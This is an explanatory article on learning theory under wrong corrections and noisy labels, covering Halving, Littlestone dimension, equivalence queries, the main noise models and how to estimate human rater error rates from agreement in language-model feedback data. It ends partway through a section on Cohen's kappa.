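# Learning from wrong corrections and false counterexamples in online and query learning

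## The correction loop and how one wrong answer breaks it

Online learning and query learning are two branches of computational learning theory, the mathematical study of how a procedure can find a rule from examples. In both, a learner proposes an answer, a teacher corrects it, and the learner revises. The teacher can be a person, a group of raters, a test suite or an automated judge. The rule the learner is trying to find is called the target, and the rules it considers possible make up the hypothesis class. Work from the 1980s proves that for many hypothesis classes, a learner in this loop makes only a limited number of mistakes, whatever the inputs. Those proofs assume that every correction is true. Real teachers sometimes give false corrections, and one is enough to invalidate the limit for the simplest learner that has such a proof.

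### Two forms of the loop

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, modeled the loop as a sequence of trials. In each trial the learner receives one input, answers 0 or 1, and then hears whether the answer was right. A single fixed target determines the correct answer in every trial. Since there are only two possible answers, a learner that hears "wrong" can infer the correct label. A mistake bound limits the number of wrong answers over the whole sequence, and it must hold for every choice and order of inputs, including an order that an adversary picks to cause mistakes.

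A mistake bound limits how many mistakes a learner makes, but not when it makes them. As Littlestone pointed out, the adversary can repeat one input any number of times before presenting one the learner cannot yet handle. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, give an example in which a generator has to produce strings from one of two languages without knowing which. The two languages have exactly n strings in common. The generator can safely produce common strings until they run out, and at step n + 1 it has to guess. It makes at most one mistake, but n can be any number, so the mistake can come arbitrarily late. A thousand trials without an error therefore do not prove that the learner has found the target.

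In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) lets the learner ask the questions. In a membership query, the learner asks for the label of an input it chooses. In an equivalence query, it submits a whole rule, and the teacher either accepts the rule or returns a counterexample, which is an input on which the rule and the target differ. Angluin illustrates this with poker, where the target is the set of pairs of hands in which the first hand beats the second. In a membership query, the learner asks whether one particular hand beats another. In an equivalence query, it might submit the rule that any hand with two or three cards of equal value wins, and the teacher could answer with a pair of twos against a pair of jacks. The teacher may return any counterexample, however uninformative, and the learner's method must still work.

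Littlestone showed that a counterexample to a submitted rule plays the same role as an online mistake. At any moment, a deterministic online learner has an answer for every possible input, and these answers together form a rule that can be submitted as an equivalence query. Any counterexample is an input on which the online learner would have erred, so it becomes the learner's next trial, and the revised rule becomes the next query. Every query after the first follows a mistake, so a learner with mistake bound M needs at most M + 1 queries. A query learner can also be converted into an online learner, which answers each input with the query learner's latest rule until that rule errs, then gives the query learner that input as a counterexample.

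### Halving and its bound

Littlestone's Halving algorithm is a simple learner for a finite hypothesis class of N rules. It keeps a list of the rules that agree with every label so far. Given a new input, it predicts the label that most rules on the list give, and in Littlestone's version it predicts 0 if there is a tie. When the label arrives, it removes every rule that gave a different one.

Halving makes at most log₂ N mistakes. To see this, suppose that it has just erred. At least half of the rules on the list gave the same wrong answer, and the label strikes all of them out, so each mistake leaves at most half of the list. After m mistakes at most N/2^m rules remain. The target, meanwhile, never disagrees with a true label, so it never leaves the list, and the list always holds at least one rule. Putting the two facts together,

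$$1 \le \text{rules remaining} \le \frac{N}{2^m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \le \log_2 N.$$

With a million rules to choose from, that is 19 mistakes at the very most.

Halving has a small mistake bound because it predicts by majority vote. In the lecture notes *Online Learning*, Sutherland and Hu (2025) compare it with a learner that follows any one rule still on its list. Each mistake is then guaranteed to remove only that rule, so the bound grows to N − 1. Both bounds hold only if the target stays on the list.

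Angluin uses the same majority vote to choose queries. The learner submits the rule that answers each input as most rules on the list do, and about log₂ N equivalence queries suffice. However, this majority rule may lie outside the hypothesis class. An example is the class of all rules that answer 1 on a single n-bit string and 0 on all others. A learner that may submit only rules from this class can need 2^n − 1 queries, because each counterexample may eliminate only the rule just submitted. If the learner may also submit the rule that answers 0 everywhere, it needs only one counterexample, because that rule is wrong only on the target's own string.

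### The Littlestone dimension

The log₂ N bound can be far too pessimistic, because the number of rules alone doesn't determine how many mistakes a learner must make. That class of single-string rules has 2^n members, so the bound allows n mistakes, yet Halving makes at most one. Halving is also not always the best learner. Littlestone constructed nine rules on eight points for which Halving can make three mistakes, while a better learner makes at most two.

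The exact answer comes from the Littlestone dimension, written d, which is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree that the hypothesis class shatters. Each branching point in the tree has an input, and the two edges below it stand for the labels 0 and 1. The class shatters the tree if, for every path from the root to a leaf, some rule in the class gives the inputs on that path exactly the labels along it.

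Consider a class of eight rules on the points 1 to 7, where rule t, for t from 1 to 8, answers 1 when x is at least t and 0 otherwise. (Rule 8 answers 0 everywhere.) The tree has point 4 at its root, and at every point the left branch is labelled 0 and the right branch 1. Below point 4 are 6 on the left and 2 on the right. Below point 6 are 7 on the left and 5 on the right, and below point 2 are 3 on the left and 1 on the right. Each of these last four points has two leaves under it, and the eight leaves, from left to right, are rules 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The path to rule 6 goes left at 4, right at 6 and left at 5, matching that rule's answers of 0, 1 and 0. The tree has depth 3, and eight rules allow no deeper one because log₂ 8 = 3, so d = 3. Littlestone has the general version, with the labels swapped, in which 2^n threshold rules on 2^n − 1 points have dimension n.

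An adversary can use a shattered tree of depth d to force d mistakes. It presents the input at the root, says the learner's answer is wrong whatever it was, follows the edge with the opposite label, and repeats from the next node. After d steps it reaches a leaf, and some rule in the class fits every label it gave, so none of its corrections was false.

Littlestone's standard optimal algorithm shows that d is also the most mistakes a good learner has to make. It keeps the same list of rules as Halving. At each input, it splits the list into the rules that answer 0 and the rules that answer 1, and predicts the answer of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. The two groups cannot both have the same dimension as the whole list, because joining their shattered trees under the current input would then form a shattered tree one level deeper. Each mistake therefore lowers the list's dimension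 by at least one. At dimension 0, a single rule remains, and it is the target if every label was true.

So d is exactly the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, stress that this holds exactly in the noiseless setting, where some rule in the class fits every label. Even when every label is true, the bound can be infinite. Sutherland and Hu show that if the threshold can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the adversary can indefinitely ask about the midpoint of the interval still in doubt and declare the learner wrong. That class therefore has infinite dimension, although a learner that trains on random samples can learn it well.

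### One false label among eight rules

Let the target be rule 6, which answers 0 on points 1 to 5 and 1 on points 6 and 7. With a truthful teacher, Halving makes at most three mistakes here.

The first input is point 4. Rules 1 to 4 answer 1 and rules 5 to 8 answer 0, so the vote is a tie and Halving answers 0, which is correct. The teacher wrongly labels the point 1, so Halving removes rules 5 to 8, including the target. Halving never restores a rule to its list, so it cannot reach the target even if every later label is correct.

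The outcome depends on which inputs come next. Suppose they are points 2 and 3, both correctly labeled 0. Point 2 removes rules 1 and 2, and point 3 removes rule 3, leaving only rule 4. Rule 4 agrees with every label the teacher has given, but it is wrong on points 4 and 5, where it answers 1 and the target answers 0.

Suppose instead that the next input is point 5. All four surviving rules answer 1, but the true label is 0, so Halving removes all of them. With no rules left, every vote is a tie, and under a literal reading of Littlestone's tie rule the learner answers 0 from then on. It then errs every time point 6 or 7 comes up, so a single false label has left the number of mistakes unbounded, where before it was at most three.

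Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, use the term anomaly for a label that a given rule does not match. Anomalies can be counted relative to the target or relative to the whole class, where the count is the smallest number that any rule in the class incurs. This distinction explains why the learner can detect the error in only one of the two endings. When rule 4 survives, the labels contain one anomaly relative to the target and none relative to the class. The learner has access only to the labels and the class, so it cannot find the error by checking consistency. When the list empties, no threshold rule fits both the label 1 at point 4 and the label 0 at point 5, so the learner can conclude that the teacher was wrong somewhere. It cannot tell where, because rules 1 to 4 fit the label at point 4 and rules 6 to 8 fit the label at point 5. Littlestone and Warmuth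 note that Halving eventually eliminates every rule whenever the labels contain an anomaly relative to the class. For anyone running such a loop, the empty list is the better outcome because it shows that an error occurred.

The query version fails in the same way. The majority vote over all eight rules is rule 5, so Angluin's learner submits it. The only true counterexample is point 5. The teacher instead returns point 4, a false counterexample because rule 5 is right there. Rules 1 to 4 remain, and their majority vote is rule 3, which is wrong on points 3, 4 and 5. If the teacher now truthfully returns point 3, only rule 4 is left, and Angluin's procedure halts and outputs it without submitting it for a check. If the teacher returns point 5, no rules are left.

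A teacher can also make the opposite error of accepting a wrong answer, and the two errors need separate rates. If a failure by the learner counts as the positive case, the false-positive rate is the share of right answers that the teacher reports as failures, and the false-negative rate is the share of wrong answers that the teacher accepts. A teacher who reports 19 of 950 right answers as failures and accepts 5 of 50 wrong ones has a false-positive rate of 2% and a false-negative rate of 10%. The two names swap if a correct answer counts as the positive case, so readers need to know which convention is used to interpret either rate.

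The two errors are not equally harmful. Littlestone's proof also covers a version of Halving that revises its list only after a reported mistake. In that version, a missed failure leaves the target on the list, but the learner gets no correction and can repeat the error for as long as the teacher keeps passing it. A false alarm removes the target at once. The ordinary version prunes after every trial, so it loses the target after either error, because passing a wrong answer amounts to supplying a false label. With equivalence queries, the worst missed failure is the acceptance of a wrong rule, which ends the loop.

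The wrong answer breaks the proof's claim that the target never leaves the list. The halving argument still holds, since the list shrank from eight rules to four when the teacher reported a mistake, but without that claim nothing guarantees that even one rule will remain. The standard optimal algorithm relies on the same claim and fails at the same step. A learner could instead allow each rule a fixed number of disagreements, or lower a rule's weight where Halving would remove it, but either approach needs a new argument that the target keeps its influence. Learning from a fallible teacher is mostly a matter of finding a guarantee that can replace the broken claim.

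### Correcting a language model

A similar loop occurs when a company releases a language model, users flag bad responses, and the company trains and releases a revised model. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, model this cycle as a series of equivalence queries, with the released model as the submitted rule and a flagged response as the counterexample. They assume that every counterexample is true and that its source treats the learner's rule and the target interchangeably, as a random choice among the points of disagreement does. Under these assumptions, on the order of d rounds are enough on average, even for a learner that can only submit rules from its own finite hypothesis class.

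The comparison with users correcting a language model is loose in several ways. Users often flag a response without supplying a better one, which Braverman and colleagues treat as a separate and harder problem. The missing correction makes no difference when there are only two labels, because rejecting one identifies the other as correct. With k possible labels, their bound rises to the order of d · k · log k rounds, and a language model could give an enormous number of responses.

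A question usually has more than one right response. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) describes a system that learns from what users write back. It first splits each message into parts, because one message can contain both a real correction and a preference among valid answers. For example, a user might write that a date is wrong and that the answer should be shorter. The wrong date is a counterexample, but if the system also records the length as a failure, it creates a false counterexample from honest feedback.

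Kleinberg and colleagues require only that the generator produce some valid string, rather than a single right answer. For a finite class of languages, they prove a bound of log₂ of the number of languages, rounded down, provided every string the teacher shows belongs to the target language. Their learner gives each language a weight. After each round, it doubles the weight of every language that contains the teacher's new string but lacks the string the generator just produced, and it sets a language's weight to zero once the teacher shows a string that the language lacks. One false example would therefore permanently eliminate the target, as in Halving. The paper gives separate bounds for noisy teachers.

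Angluin doubted that a human expert could answer equivalence queries correctly, and nobody can inspect a language model's response to every possible prompt. Her substitute is to draw inputs at random, ask the expert to classify each one, and treat any disagreement with the learner's rule as a counterexample. If enough draws produce no counterexample, the rule is probably wrong on only a small share of inputs from the same source. This guarantee is weaker than exact correctness, and it still assumes that the expert's labels are true.

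Training a model on a wrong correction shifts its parameters rather than removing rules from a list, as Halving does, so later corrections can undo the update. But Halving's bound depends on the number of rules in its list, and the model has no such list, so the bound does not apply to it even when every correction is true.

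## The kinds of teacher error and how much of each can be tolerated

Any guarantee for a learner with a fallible teacher depends on how the teacher errs as well as how often, so whoever runs the loop has to choose an error model before claiming one. A learner can still find the target when nearly half the labels are wrong if the errors are random, but when an adversary places them, an error rate of about 9% can be enough to rule out 90% accuracy.

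### Random noise

Angluin and Laird defined random classification noise in *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988). The learner receives inputs drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and the teacher flips each label independently with the same probability η. This rate must be below one half, because at one half the labels contain no information about the target.

There may now be no rule that agrees with every label, so Angluin and Laird's learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest. Take a rule that is wrong on a share e of inputs. It disagrees with the teacher when the rule is wrong and the label is true, or when the rule is right and the label is false. Its expected rate of disagreement is

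$$e(1-\eta) + (1-e)\eta = \eta + e(1-2\eta).$$

The target has true error e = 0 and disagrees with the noisy labels at rate η. Every other rule disagrees more often, by an amount proportional to its true error. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes this as preserving the expected ordering of the rules.

Suppose the target is rule 6 of the eight threshold rules on points 1 to 7, all seven points are equally likely, and η = 0.245. Over 7,000 examples, rule 6 disagrees with 1,715 labels on average, rule 5 with 2,225 and rule 4 with 2,735. One false label at point 4 was enough to make Halving discard the target, but here it only adds one to the target's count of disagreements.

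In a finite sample the counts vary, and a bad rule can come out ahead by luck. Call a rule bad if its error exceeds ε. Its expected disagreement rate is then at least s = ε(1 − 2η) above the target's. For it to win, either the target's observed rate must rise by half of that gap or the bad rule's must fall by half. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of m independent draws strays from its expectation, makes the probability of each event at most e^(−ms²/2). Adding these up over a class of N rules, the learner avoids every bad rule with probability at least 1 − δ if

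$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}.$$

Noise multiplies the number of examples in the formula by 1/(1 − 2η)². Where a rule and the target differ, a true label counts for the target and a false one against it, so the target's average lead per label is (1 − η) − η = 1 − 2η. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving this lead quadruples the number of examples needed. The factor is about 3.8 at η = 0.245, about 14.8 at η = 0.37, and 2,500 at η = 0.49. With eight rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 4,440 examples at η = 0.245 and 17,070 at η = 0.37. These are upper limits, and Angluin and Laird report that Laird later improved the dependence on accuracy from 1/ε² to 1/ε.

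The learner doesn't need to know η in advance. No rule has an expected disagreement rate below η, so the lowest observed rate estimates η. Angluin and Laird's procedure tries an upper bound of 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, drawing more examples each time, and stops when some rule's disagreement rate falls clearly below the current bound. This works only if the target is in the class, because otherwise the estimate includes the rules' own errors as well as the teacher's.

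Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can also take too much computation. Angluin and Laird proved the problem NP-complete even for rules that output 1 when every feature on some list is present. The sample bound still holds for these rules, but a practical learner needs another way to search for one.

The error rate may change over time. In *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, Kearns let an adversary fix in advance the probability of error at each position in the sequence, so errors can arrive in long bursts. If the average probability stays below one half and the errors do not depend on the inputs, the learner can still learn the same classes efficiently by first shuffling its examples.

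### Rates that depend on the input

Teachers usually err more on hard inputs, but random classification noise assumes the same error rate on every input. Massart noise lets the error rate η(x) vary with the input x, as long as it never exceeds some bound η below one half. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) calls Massart noise more realistic because it allows this variation.

The limit has to hold at every input, not just on average. Angluin and Laird give an example with two inputs, a and b, and a target that answers 1 on both. Input a makes up 10% of the draws, and its label is wrong 60% of the time. Input b makes up the other 90%, and its label is wrong 48% of the time. Overall, 49.2% of labels are wrong and so disagree with the target. A rule that answers 0 on a and 1 on b disagrees with only 47.2% of labels. The learner will choose this wrong rule, and more examples will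 only make that more certain.

If the error rate on every input stays below the limit, the target's answer is always the more likely label. A bad rule then still disagrees with the labels at least ε(1 − 2η) more often than the target does, so Angluin and Laird's argument still applies. According to *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025), the number of examples needed is essentially the same as without noise, provided that η is not close to one half.

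Computation is the harder part. The standard test case is the halfspace, a rule that labels an input by which side of a flat boundary it lies on. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, gave the first efficient learner that works for any distribution of inputs. The rule it learns disagrees with at most a fraction η + ε of the noisy labels. This guarantee can be weak, because η is the highest error rate at any input and the average may be far lower. Nasser and Tiegel (2022), in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, proved that a broad class of efficient learners, those that use only estimated proportions, cannot guarantee an error rate below η even when the overwhelming majority of examples are noiseless. A teacher who errs 30% of the time on a few rare inputs and never elsewhere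 could leave such a learner unable to guarantee an error rate below 30%.

Efficient learners can reach the best possible error when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms*, built an efficient test to run on the training set first. It passes with high probability when the inputs are Gaussian and the labels come from a halfspace with Massart noise at a rate bounded strictly below one half. Whenever it passes, the learner can certify that its rule is close to the best halfspace. If it rejects, some assumption failed, but the test doesn't identify which one. The paper also showed that, under standard hardness assumptions, no such test can be efficient if error rates of exactly one half are allowed.

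Some inputs have no clear answer. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (2026) gives blurry images and ambiguous text as cases where a fixed limit on the error rate below one half is too strict. Its alternative, Tsybakov noise, allows a small fraction of inputs to have error rates arbitrarily close to one half.

### Malicious noise

In the malicious model, an adversary replaces each example with probability β by any input and any label it likes. The adversary knows the target, the distribution of inputs and the learner's current state. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no learner can then guarantee an error below ε if

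$$\beta \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

For an error of 10%, the limit is 1/11, or about 9.1%. Extra examples and computing power do not change it. The result applies to any class containing two rules, A and B, and four inputs such that both rules output 1 on v and 0 on x, only A outputs 1 on u, and only B outputs 1 on w.

In the proof, the adversary makes the data the same whether the target is A or B. Suppose the learner can request positive and negative examples separately and draws 110 of each. With β = 1/11, the adversary supplies about 10 in each group. If A is the target, suppose the 100 correct positive examples are 90 copies of v and 10 of u, and the adversary adds 10 copies of w. If B is the target, suppose they are 90 copies of v and 10 of w, and the adversary adds 10 copies of u. Either way, the learner receives 90 copies of v, 10 of u and 10 of w. The adversary can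 do the same with the negative examples, so that the learner receives 90 copies of x, 10 of u and 10 of w under both targets.

The learner must still answer 0 or 1 on u. If it answers 1 and the target is B, it is wrong on 10% of the true negatives. If it answers 0 and the target is A, it is wrong on 10% of the true positives. In general, the two sets of data match when β = (1 − β)ε, or β = ε/(1 + ε). An adversary with a higher β can still make them match by acting honestly part of the time.

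Rules that toss coins are an exception. A rule that answers at random on u and w is wrong on only 5% of the positives and 5% of the negatives, whichever target is true. Kearns and Li remark that their results extend to randomized rules, but this construction does not. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* describes a randomized strategy for the class of all subsets of a finite set that tolerates rates up to nearly 2ε/(1 + 2ε), which is 16.7% at ε = 10%.

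Kearns and Li also showed that, below the limit, choosing a rule with close to the fewest disagreements works if β is under ε/4, which is 2.5% for an error of 10%. Finding such a rule may again be intractable. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) restates the general guarantee for an efficient learner that needs m true examples, which covers rates on the order of the smaller of ε and (log m)/m. With m = 1,000, (ln m)/m is about 0.7%. At that rate, roughly one in a thousand samples of 1,000 examples contains no errors, so a learner can draw enough samples that one is likely to be clean, learn a rule from each, and test the rules on further examples.

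Much of the damage comes from the adversary's control over the inputs. Diochnos shows that when malicious noise affects only the labels, picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels is statistically no harder than under random noise. But a modest amount of data poisoning can make the same method return a catastrophically bad rule. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) attributes the difference to where the errors fall, because adversarial noise can concentrate on the rare inputs that a learner depends on. For example, a teacher who gets 1% of labels wrong may get every label wrong for a kind of input that makes up 1% of the data.

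Using only one kind of example also lowers the error rate a learner can tolerate. Kearns and Li proved that, for most classes, a learner given only positive examples cannot tolerate an error rate of ε/(1 + ε), even when the errors are random. With both positive and negative examples, the tolerable rate of random errors for a finite class approaches one half.

### Budgets, fractions and omissions

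Under an error budget, at most k labels in the whole sequence are wrong, and an adversary chooses which ones. This model assumes no distribution over inputs, so it suits online learning. For a class with a finite mistake bound, the number of mistakes the learner makes stays finite and grows with k.

A limit on the fraction of lies is much weaker than a limit on their number, because the number allowed grows with the sequence. At 2%, a teacher may give 20 wrong labels in 1,000 trials and 2,000 in 100,000. No finite mistake bound is possible under such a limit. Suppose two rules agree on input y and differ on input x. The teacher presents x in every fiftieth trial, always with the label 1, and presents y with its true label in all the others. Every label is true if the correct label for x is 1, and 2% are false if it is 0. The learner receives the same sequence in both cases, so whatever it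 predicts on x, it makes infinitely many mistakes under at least one of the two rules. A low error rate is still possible. Kearns and Li's results also cover an adversary who alters a fixed fraction of a random sample.

In the omission model, the teacher never lies but sometimes answers "I don't know". Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues studied this model in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (1997), partly because of a failed experiment by Lang and Baum. In that experiment, a program learning to recognize handwritten digits asked people about blurred images midway between a 5 and a 7, and their answers were very inconsistent. Letting people decline to answer would have replaced many of those errors with omissions.

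An omission is never worse than a lie, because a learner that tolerates lies can replace each "I don't know" with a guess. Angluin and colleagues left open whether every class that is efficiently learnable with omissions is also learnable with lies. Earlier, in *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, Angluin and Slonim studied how to learn monotone DNF formulas, which answer 1 when all the features on at least one of several lists are present, from a teacher with random gaps in its knowledge. If counterexamples are truthful, their learner efficiently finds the exact target with high probability at any omission rate below one. An adversary who chooses the gaps can force exponential work by withholding answers on just a quarter of all inputs, those where the first two features are both present. Membership queries are then useless against targets that have both features on every list.

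### Errors that come back

An error is persistent if it returns unchanged when the learner repeats the question. A test suite with a wrong expected value, for example, will fail the same correct program on every run. If errors are not persistent, the learner may get a correct answer by asking again. When each answer is independently wrong 24.5% of the time, the majority of eleven answers is wrong only about 3% of the time. Angluin and colleagues credit Sakakibara with the general technique of repeating every query until the answer is almost certain.

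A learner can make non-persistent errors persistent by caching, or storing the first answer to each question and reusing it. Any method built for persistent errors therefore also works with non-persistent ones. The reverse is not true, because a persistent teacher always repeats its first answer, so asking again gives the learner no new information. Caching also loses useful information, since two different answers to the same question prove that at least one is wrong.

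Persistence changes what the random-noise bound means. In the example with seven points, 7,000 labels involve 7,000 independent coin tosses if the errors are fresh, but only seven if they persist. With probability 24.5%, persistence makes all 1,000 or so labels for point 5 wrong, and rule 5 then fits those labels better than the target does. When inputs almost never repeat, each label is a new toss, so persistence makes no difference to the bound. One persistent error on a frequent input can use up any error budget that counts wrong labels, so Angluin and colleagues instead limit the set of inputs with wrong answers. In the malicious model, neither persistence nor its absence protects the learner, because the adversary can repeat a wrong label or change it at will.

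### Statistical queries

Kearns found a general way to make learners tolerate random noise. In his model, the learner never handles an individual example. It submits a statistical query, which asks how often some yes-or-no property of an input and its true label holds, and receives an estimate within a tolerance α. If the property reverses whenever the label flips, as "the label is 1" does, then its true frequency P and its frequency in the noisy data are related by

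$$P_{\text{noisy}} = (1-\eta)P + \eta(1-P), \qquad\text{so}\qquad P = \frac{P_{\text{noisy}}-\eta}{1-2\eta}.$$

If 39.8% of the labels are 1 and η = 0.245, the true share is 30%. When the label matters only on some inputs, Kearns corrects the estimate for those inputs alone. Dividing by 1 − 2η also magnifies the sampling error, so the number of examples needed grows with 1/(α(1 − 2η))², the same noise factor as in Angluin and Laird's bound. If η is unknown, the learner runs once for each of many closely spaced guesses of η and keeps the rule that agrees best with the noisy labels.

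A conjunction is a rule that outputs 1 when certain features are all present. The original learner for conjunctions strikes a feature off its list as soon as one positive example lacks it, so a single example wrongly labeled positive can permanently eliminate a necessary feature. Kearns's converted version estimates how often each feature is missing from positive examples and strikes off only those missing at an appreciable rate. He found that almost every class with a known efficient learner allows a similar conversion. The notable exception is parity, where the target is whether a hidden subset of bits contains an odd number of ones. With true labels, a learner can find the subset by solving a system of equations, but Kearns proved that no efficient statistical-query learner for parity exists.

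The conversion works by correcting a proportion, so it does not help Halving or a query learner that revises its rule after each counterexample. A single counterexample provides no proportion to correct, and a long list of them is not a random sample that the formula could correct, because the teacher chooses which ones to return. Asking again will not expose a false counterexample if it is persistent. These learners would have to be redesigned so that each revision depends on many randomly drawn inputs.

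### What would show that a model is wrong

Most of the refuting observations below require a sample of labels that someone has verified independently.

| Error model | Assumption | Still achievable | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Each label flips independently with the same probability η, below ½ | Any accuracy, with examples growing as 1/(1 − 2η)² | The error rate is clearly higher on some kinds of input than on others |
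| Massart noise | Each input has its own flip rate, none above some η below ½ | Any accuracy with enough examples, though efficient learners may do much worse | Fresh labels for some input are wrong at least half the time |
| Malicious noise | An adversary replaces each example with probability β | Error ε if β is below ε/4; impossible for fixed-answer rules from ε/(1 + ε) | The share of bad examples clearly exceeds β; no pattern of errors can refute the model |
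| Error budget | At most k labels are wrong in the whole sequence | A finite number of mistakes that grows with k | More than k verified errors, or more than k disagreements for every rule in a class known to contain the target |
| Fixed fraction of lies | At most a set share of labels is wrong, in any positions | A low error rate on random inputs if the share is well below ε, but no finite mistake bound | Verified errors exceed the set share |
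| Omissions | Every answer is true or "I don't know" | Exact learning of some classes if the gaps are random; possibly exponential cost if an adversary picks them | One wrong answer |
| Non-persistent error | Each repetition gives a new, independent answer | The true label, by majority, if the error rate is below ½ | A verified error keeps coming back unchanged |
| Persistent error | A repeated question always gets the same answer | Only what answers on other inputs reveal | One changed answer |

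## Measuring how often human raters are wrong

The number of examples a learner needs under random noise depends on η, the share of labels that are wrong. A company that pays people to compare a language model's responses can't observe η directly, because it has no list of true labels, but it can estimate the rate in three ways. It can give the same item to two raters and count how often they agree, but this doesn't detect mistakes that both of them make. It can compare a rater's answers with an expert's, but this also counts the expert's mistakes as the rater's. It can also ask the same rater again later, but this doesn't detect mistakes that the rater repeats.

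### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose two raters each pick the better of two responses. One response really is better, and each rater picks it with probability a, independently of the other. The raters agree when both are right, which has probability a², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)². (With only two options, two wrong raters always pick the same one.) The agreement rate A is therefore

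$$A = a^2 + (1-a)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

If the raters agree 63% of the time, each rater is right about 75.5% of the time. If they agree 73% of the time, each is right about 84% of the time. The error rates are 24.5% and 16%, well below the disagreement rates of 37% and 27%, because one wrong rater is enough to cause a disagreement. Anyone who mistook the 37% disagreement rate for the error rate would plan for 14.8 times as many examples as with clean labels, when 3.8 times as many would be enough.

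The agreement rate A also gives the noise factor 1/(1 − 2η)² directly. Substituting η = 1 − a into the formula gives 2A − 1 = (1 − 2η)², so the factor equals 1/(2A − 1), which is 2.2 at 73% agreement.

The equation has a second solution, 1 − a. Raters who are right 24.5% of the time also agree with each other 63% of the time, so agreement alone doesn't show that raters do better than chance. The conversion also assumes that the two raters are equally accurate. If their accuracies are a and b, then 2A − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1), so 63% agreement could also come from one perfect rater and one who is right 63% of the time.

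### Agreement rates from 2020 to 2022

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI hired people to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. These labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time in the training data, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, plus or minus four points. Researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest, which convert to accuracies of 77% and 89%. Agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons, but the conversion doesn't apply to that figure because raters who talk to each other are no longer independent.

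For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank responses to a much wider range of prompts. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. These rates convert to accuracies of 84% and 87%. The first group agreed less often even though OpenAI had used a screening test to select only that group.

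*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a lower figure. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn, and they agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, a rate described there as poor. That rate implies that the crowdworkers were right 75.5% of the time only if the researchers were equally accurate. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the crowdworkers were right about 66% of the time.

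The summarization data allow a rough check on whether labelers err independently. If they do, and each is right 83% of the time, the majority of three should be right 92% of the time. That majority should agree with a researcher who is right 84% of the time on about 79% of comparisons. OpenAI observed 77%, up from 72% for a single labeler, which is close enough to the prediction that the labelers probably didn't share many errors that the researchers avoided. The check can't detect errors that labelers and researchers shared.

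### Shared mistakes and differences of taste

The conversion overstates accuracy when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose that on 20% of comparisons, both raters choose the worse response because neither checks for a particular flaw. If they agree on 73% of all comparisons, they agree on about 66% of the rest, where the conversion gives an accuracy of 78.5%. Their overall accuracy is then 0.8 × 78.5%, or about 63%, rather than 84%.

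In Anthropic's data, crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work, and the company didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. This is a plausible source of shared mistakes, because two raters who don't check a link will tend to make the same choice.

What raters have heard about a model can also bias them in the same direction. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked with one of six language models after reading a description that matched, overstated or understated its abilities. Those who read the overstated description began with a higher opinion of the model than those who read the understated one, and after three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed. The quality of their work depended on which model they used, and the description had no detectable effect on it. The study measured general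 impressions, and choices between two responses may be less susceptible. Still, raters who have all read the same announcement could share a bias that measuring their agreement would not reveal.

Legitimate differences of taste have the opposite effect. Suppose that 30% of comparisons have no better response, perhaps because one answer is brief and the other thorough, and that raters split evenly on them. They agree on half of these by chance. To reach 73% agreement overall, they must agree on about 83% of the rest, which corresponds to an accuracy of 91%. Raters who are right 63%, 84% or 91% of the time can therefore all produce the same 73% agreement, so their accuracy can't be determined from the agreement rate alone.

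### Cohen's kappa

Two raters who guess at random still agree on half of all two-way choices, and on more than half if both favor the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If A is the observed agreement and A_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label, then

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_e}{1 - A_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level.

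Suppose two raters check 1,000 responses, of which 50 are harmful, and each is independently right 95% of the time on both harmful and harmless responses. On average, each rater marks 95 responses as harmful, and the two agree on 905. Two raters who each marked 9.5% of responses at random would agree on 0.095² + 0.905² = 82.8% of all responses. Kappa is therefore (0.905 − 0.828)/(1 − 0.828), or about 0.45.

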